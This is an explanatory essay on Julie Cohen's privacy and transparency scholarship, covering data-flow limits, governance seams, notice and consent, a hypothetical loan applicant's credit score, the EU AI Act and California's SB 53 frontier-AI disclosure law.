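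The law professor Brett Frischmann liked the idea but not the metaphor. In *Some thoughts on Julie Cohen's new book Configuring the Networked Self* (2012), he worried that talk of "gaps" makes control the norm and freedom the exception. He asked whether the public domain is a gap in copyright law or copyright law is a gap in the public domain. The choice affects who has to justify themselves. If separate records are seen as a gap in an otherwise connected system, Ray has to explain why the benefits office shouldn't have his shopping data, when otherwise the office would have to explain why it needs it. Frischmann also wanted more detail on how to put the idea into practice.

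### Whose gaps, and how many?

Gaps protect people regardless of what they are doing. A nurse who abused patients in one state may find work in another because the two licensing boards don't share files. Incompatible formats that prevent an employer from seeing a diagnosis can also prevent emergency room staff from learning about an allergy. Large firms are especially good at exploiting gaps because they can afford lawyers to find areas that fall between regulators' authority. When records are missing, people guess, as Strahilevitz argued employers do when they can't check for criminal convictions.

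In 2013 Cohen left open whether some claims to privacy deserve no protection, and she wanted more openness from those who run information systems, so she didn't mean to protect every gap. But semantic discontinuity describes how systems fit together, so a legislator can't determine from it which people should benefit when systems fit poorly.

It is also unclear how much discontinuity is enough. In 2013 Cohen called for criteria to assess it and strategies to maintain an adequate baseline, but she didn't supply the criteria or define the baseline. Counting unlinked databases wouldn't work, because a single link between medical and employment records could hurt the warehouse worker more than twenty links between supermarket loyalty schemes.

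Machine learning makes the problem worse, as Cohen recognised in 2019. Engineers design predictive systems to fill in missing data, so these systems can close a gap between two databases without anyone linking them. A system barred from using race as a variable can infer it from the media people consume or the hair products they buy. The worker's employer might never see his clinic file and still guess from his hours that he is depressed.

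### Low flow

Cohen responded in 2019 by proposing limits on the flow of data itself. She compared them to rules requiring low-flow showerheads and toilets to save water. For some data she would allow no flow at all, as with firewalls around critical systems, or border controls on farm produce that keep out invasive species. Under such limits, a fitness band might send its maker one weekly total instead of a reading every few seconds, and send an insurer nothing. The limits would be built into the hardware or code, and users couldn't trade them away for convenience.

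Cohen considered a less drastic technique called differential privacy, in which analysts add random noise to data so that researchers can find patterns but can't identify individuals. She thought it useful but insufficient. It fails where people use their devices and where outside apps connect to a platform. It also can't distinguish a study of disease from a study of how to target people by personality.

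Cohen replied to the charge that mandatory limits are paternalistic by arguing that designers who build for seamless data harvesting restrict people's choices too. This is a weaker reply to the complaint that limits make services less useful. Many people like it when their phone reads a restaurant booking in their email and tells them when to leave, and a rule limiting data flows might take that away.

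The plumbing comparison also raises the problem of measurement again. A regulator can limit a showerhead's flow in litres per minute, but Cohen offers no such unit for personal data. She acknowledges that the rules would have to bind machine-learning systems that search for ways around them, which would require active oversight. She also notes that it has become easier to raise the price of water, while data harvesting is still cheap and hard to police.

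### Gaps with a gatekeeper

*Governance Seams* (Frischmann and Ohm, 2023) supplied some of the practical detail that Frischmann had found missing in 2012. It cites Cohen's book among earlier arguments for building friction into technology. It defines a governance seam as a boundary where deliberate friction lets people make and enforce rules about what crosses it.

One of their examples is anonymous marking. A registrar gives each student a number, the professor marks the numbered papers, and the registrar then matches the marks to the names. The school holds one list of names and numbers and another of numbers and marks. A clerk could combine the two in seconds, so the protection comes from rules about who may combine them and when. In 2002, the advertising company DoubleClick accepted a larger version of this separation when it promised several state attorneys general that it would keep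 data from its different customers apart. Because the boundary was definite, an auditor could check whether the company had kept its promise.

Using Frischmann and Ohm's approach, the benefits office can specify who may compare the disability rolls with payroll records, how often they may do it, what information they get back, and who checks the process. Regulators can preserve an existing boundary, restore one that a company has removed, or draw a new one.

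A seam can also matter when no personal data crosses it. Frischmann and Ohm argue that a school weakens the boundary between school and home when it sends laptops home with its pupils, even if no data leaks, because the school's settings compete with the parents' rules. This resembles Cohen's claim about exposure, that technology can change a place without anyone learning anything about the people in it.

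But someone is usually in charge of a seam and can open it. Cohen also valued the gaps that nobody planned or runs, like the ones around the warehouse worker, and those are harder to write into a rule. Frischmann and Ohm acknowledge that every seam gives power to somebody. Their longest example is the home. Its walls and doors keep out strangers and, without a warrant, usually the police, but they also make it easier for the most powerful person inside to control everyone else.

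## Does Cohen reject transparency as a way to govern algorithms?

No, Cohen has wanted both system transparency and gaps that keep data from flowing freely since at least 2012. But she rejects the belief that people can protect themselves once a firm has told them how its system works. Her views on what firms should disclose, and to whom, have developed over time.

### Watching the watchers

In her 2008 essay, Cohen complained that informational transparency ran only one way. She didn't propose making it run both ways, which is an obvious remedy, and she criticised a well-known version of that idea.

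That version is sousveillance, or "watching from below", which Steve Mann practises with a wearable camera. When a guard objects, Mann answers that he doesn't control the camera and that his "controller" decides whether to turn it off. A guard might give much the same answer to a customer who complained about the shop's cameras. Cohen thinks this is brilliant as political performance art, but she objects when Mann treats constant sousveillance as a good way to live and when he dismisses privacy regulation as a "pacifier".

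Suppose the woman in the plaza films the building's cameras. The owner still decides where they point and who sees the tapes, and she still has nobody to complain to. Her filming, a form of sousveillance, leaves both the architecture and the inequality in place. Cohen adds that if everyone did it, people would probably get more used to exposure.

Alongside Mann she cites David Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998). Brin argued that cameras would spread whatever the law said, so the choice was whether only the authorities could look through them or citizens could watch the authorities too. His argument is harder to dismiss, because his citizens would see into the control room. The bystander's video of the Seattle police officer did prompt the police to review their tactics. But a police force has to answer to the public for what such a video shows, and the owner of an office building mostly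 doesn't.

### Operational transparency and accountability

By 2013 Cohen was directly asking for "adequate levels of operational transparency" about how firms and governments process information. She wanted it alongside semantic discontinuity because modulation gets its power from both precision and secrecy. The gaps that semantic discontinuity creates make modulation less precise, but a shopper who doesn't know that an app picked a price for her still can't object to it, however little data the app holds.

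Cohen wanted more than published code. She argued that regulators should pay attention to technical design from the outset and not leave the standards to industry groups. She also wanted designers to experiment with interfaces that interrupt people's comfort and draw attention to the process. For instance, a shopping app might show a customer the prices it had offered other people that day.

In 2019 Cohen made operational transparency part of a larger idea, "operational accountability". She took up the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's proposed "right to co-determine how we will be read", but feared that the wording would lead back to individuals ticking boxes. By her definition, accountability requires those who run a system to answer to the communities it affects for its results, and to give those communities a say, sometimes as a group, in how the system reads them. Regulators would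 need new techniques for checking machine-learning systems, and the skill to use them on the public's behalf.

One of her examples is work by Upturn, a technology policy organisation, on alternative data that could help lenders identify reliable borrowers among poorer people without conventional credit histories. Another is Hildebrandt's proposal to have machine-learning systems produce competing interpretations, so that policymakers don't treat one pattern as the truth. Cohen doesn't explain who would speak for the borrowers or what happens if the lender disagrees with them, so their "say" could be anything from a veto to a consultation that the lender ignores.

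Accountability can also require more personal data. Cohen points out that nobody can instruct a system to avoid racial disparities without collecting information about race. She imagines a grocery chain that may use purchase records only for compatible purposes, such as food coupons. To enforce that limit, someone would have to follow the records wherever they went and police every inference drawn from them. She concludes that this would increase surveillance and still wouldn't work. She directs the argument at rules that give individuals control over their data, but her own audits face a milder form of the same problem.

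### What is wrong with notice and consent?

American privacy law relies mainly on notice and consent. In 2019 Cohen objected that the notices are vague, often because firms don't yet know how they will use the data and don't want to limit themselves. A notice may not distinguish between remembering a customer's preferences and tracking her across websites. Even a truthful notice can mislead, since marketers know how to present accurate facts so that people buy, and designers can make "agree" the easiest button to find. Machine learning further weakens customers' choice, because a firm can infer the income that a customer refused to state.

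Better notices might not help. They would give people more to read about a future they can't predict, and many would still click "agree". Firms could then say that their consent was fully informed. Cohen concludes that when disclosure is used to support consent, "the cure may be worse than the disease".

In the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021), she applied this argument to bills before Congress. In Europe, where the law often requires consent, smaller firms had begun to share automated panels that pass a user's choices to every member firm. The user still can't change how any of them processes data, so Cohen called the consent a "fig leaf". She also wrote that European law requires data protection "by design" but doesn't specify the designs, so regulators often pursue firms for faulty disclosures instead.

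Cohen wanted regulators to set design requirements and use audits and stress tests like those in banking. She also wanted penalties that firms couldn't treat as a running cost, including the surrender of profits and personal liability for executives. But her Knight Institute essay still argued that both firms and their regulators should be required to be transparent to the public, with less deference to claims of secrecy.

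### An applicant who gets a full explanation

Suppose Dana applies for a car loan. The lender's software starts everyone at 700 points and refuses anyone below 630. Dana scores 580, and the lender explains exactly why. It deducted 25 points for a late phone bill, 55 for moving house three times in two years, and 40 because she has been in her job for less than a year. She started the job eight months ago, and the phone bill belongs to a former flatmate.

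If the lender corrects the error, Dana has 605 points and still doesn't get the loan. In four months she will regain the 40 points for her job and qualify with 645. The explanation is worth having, since without it she might have reapplied then with 620 points and failed again because of someone else's bill. But if a rule also stopped the lender from counting house moves, she would have 660 points once the error was fixed and could have the car now.

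| What Dana wants | What she can now do | What she still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| To remove the phone bill | Send proof that it isn't hers | A regulator or court that can make the lender correct its records |
| To qualify later | Stay in her job and reapply in four months | The lender keeping the same formula |
| To stop house moves counting against her | Argue that people who move often still repay | A rule that forbids lenders to count moves |
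| To borrow now | Look for a lender that ignores house moves | A real alternative, at a price she can afford |
| To know whether the formula is harder on some groups | Compare notes with other applicants | A regulator that can demand everyone's records |

Cohen's 2019 conditions for making disclosure effective address much of the last column. She wanted new tools for audit and explanation, scepticism towards broad claims of trade secrecy, and consumer laws that guarantee people acceptable terms even if they refuse to give certain information. Under such a law, Dana might withhold her old addresses and still get a reasonable offer. Cohen noted that these laws are increasingly rare in the United States, where they conflict with ideas about freedom of contract.

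Dana's formula is also unusually simple. Cohen cites scholars who question whether anyone can explain some machine-learning systems, and whether an explanation is a meaningful remedy when the real complaint is unfair treatment. Dana's case supports the second doubt, because she understands the deduction for moving house and still thinks it is unfair.

### Who should be able to look?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise a similar doubt in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that seeing inside a system doesn't mean understanding it, and that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. It can also leave individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do. They recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and machines. In Dana's case that would include whoever supplied the phone records and whoever set the cut-off, neither of whom appears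 in her list of deductions.

In *Access to Algorithms* (2020), Hannah Bloch-Wehba argues that public-records laws and the constitutional right of access to government proceedings can give the public access to the algorithms that government agencies use, even when private vendors want to keep them secret. These rights don't depend on consent. A journalist can request records about a benefits formula without being a claimant, and can publish what she finds. In her Knight Institute essay, Cohen is less optimistic about the American Freedom of Information Act, because the Act's exemptions protect trade secrets and law-enforcement operations. The two positions are compatible, since Bloch-Wehba largely argues for overcoming such secrecy. But public-records law wouldn't normally give Dana access to a private lender's files.

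The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different worry in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), which develops Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency pushes people to invent reasons to give the public. Experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow, and if they must justify everything to the public, they may stop acting on those reasons. An experienced loan officer might know which seasonal workers reliably catch up on their payments in autumn, but refuse them all because she can't prove it on a form. This resembles the informational transparency that Cohen described in 2008, although Nguyen is writing about experts who answer to the public. His argument has less force against publishing a formula, because a formula doesn't exercise professional judgement. It matters more for Cohen's proposal that regulators should be transparent too, because they rely on judgement.

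Frank Pasquale's "qualified transparency" avoids some of these problems by limiting who looks. He proposed in 2010 that expert public bodies should be able to inspect how search engines and other internet intermediaries work, without the firms having to publish everything. The inspectors could keep genuine trade secrets confidential, and outsiders would find it harder to game the system. This could be more useful to Dana than an explanation of her own case. An inspector with 50,000 loan files could find out whether people who move house really repay less often, which she can't learn from one file. Cohen cited Pasquale's proposal in 2013 when she called for operational transparency, so the documented influence here runs from him to her. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, which is a reason to make them report on their own work.

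Daniel Susser also defends public notices. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019), he accepts that people can't make meaningful decisions from privacy notices but argues that this is a problem with consent, not with notice. Notices can still help people understand what is happening to their data, and regulators and journalists can use them to catch a firm that breaks its word. Cohen observes that European regulators often bring cases over faulty disclosures. This shows that a notice gives a regulator something to enforce, as Susser's argument would suggest, but also that enforcing notices can become a substitute for deciding what firms may do.

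### Disclosure under current law

Cohen's recent work gives her more reason to doubt that individual rights are enough. Cohen (2025) argues in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* that the power of the very rich men who dominate the largest technology companies is largely immune, by design, to the usual tools of economic regulation. They have never had to accept more accountability in exchange for more scale. Cofone (2026) reviews the article in *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It* and concludes that individual data rights are "too small for the job".

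Cohen still wants disclosure. *Public Utility for What?* (2026) calls meaningful access to information about AI training data "a necessary first step". Some companies, including Meta, have argued for publishing AI models and their weights, the numerical settings a model learns in training. Cohen replies that this leaves out the data, which Meta and other leading developers treat as proprietary. She points to *Datasheets for Datasets*, a project by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that offers a standard way to document datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Cohen wants such disclosure to be "mandatory and enforced", and she doesn't trust companies or outside auditors to ensure it by themselves. She answers the objection that disclosure would violate privacy by arguing that a developer can reveal where its data came from and how it is organised without releasing all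 of it.

Cohen applies this argument to the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission can demand further information and impose fines. She thinks these rules still reveal too little about how data collected to hold people's attention affects what models do. Regulators would need new methods of risk assessment to find out.

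The Act's rules on credit scoring bear more directly on Dana, though Cohen doesn't apply her argument to them herself. If Dana lived in the EU, a lender using a high-risk scoring system would have to tell her so. If its decision seriously affected her, she could ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. She could also complain to a regulator, but the right to an explanation doesn't include a right to a loan or a new decision. The Act does more for her by requiring the system's developer to manage risks, check the quality of its data and allow for human oversight. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The delay affects the requirements that come closest to what Cohen asks for.

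Dana could already use EU data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer whom a phone company had rejected because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the firm responsible for the assessment must explain clearly how it used her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. This is close to Pasquale's qualified transparency, because the firm can't decide alone what to keep secret.

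California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) deals with a different danger, and again this report, not Cohen, is applying her ideas to it. The largest developers of frontier models must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and the Act protects certain employees who report dangers.

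SB 53 avoids part of Cohen's criticism because this disclosure doesn't depend on anyone's consent and breaking the rules has consequences. But each developer writes its own framework. Although the attorney general can act if a company fails to follow its framework, the Act doesn't set a general limit on how dangerous a model may be. The public also sees less than the state does, because developers may redact trade secrets and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, the route to disclosure that Bloch-Wehba favours.

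Congress could remove even these powers. Some federal proposals would override state AI laws but spare "generally applicable" ones. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that SB 53 probably wouldn't qualify, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would displace state law only on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk, the area SB 53 covers.
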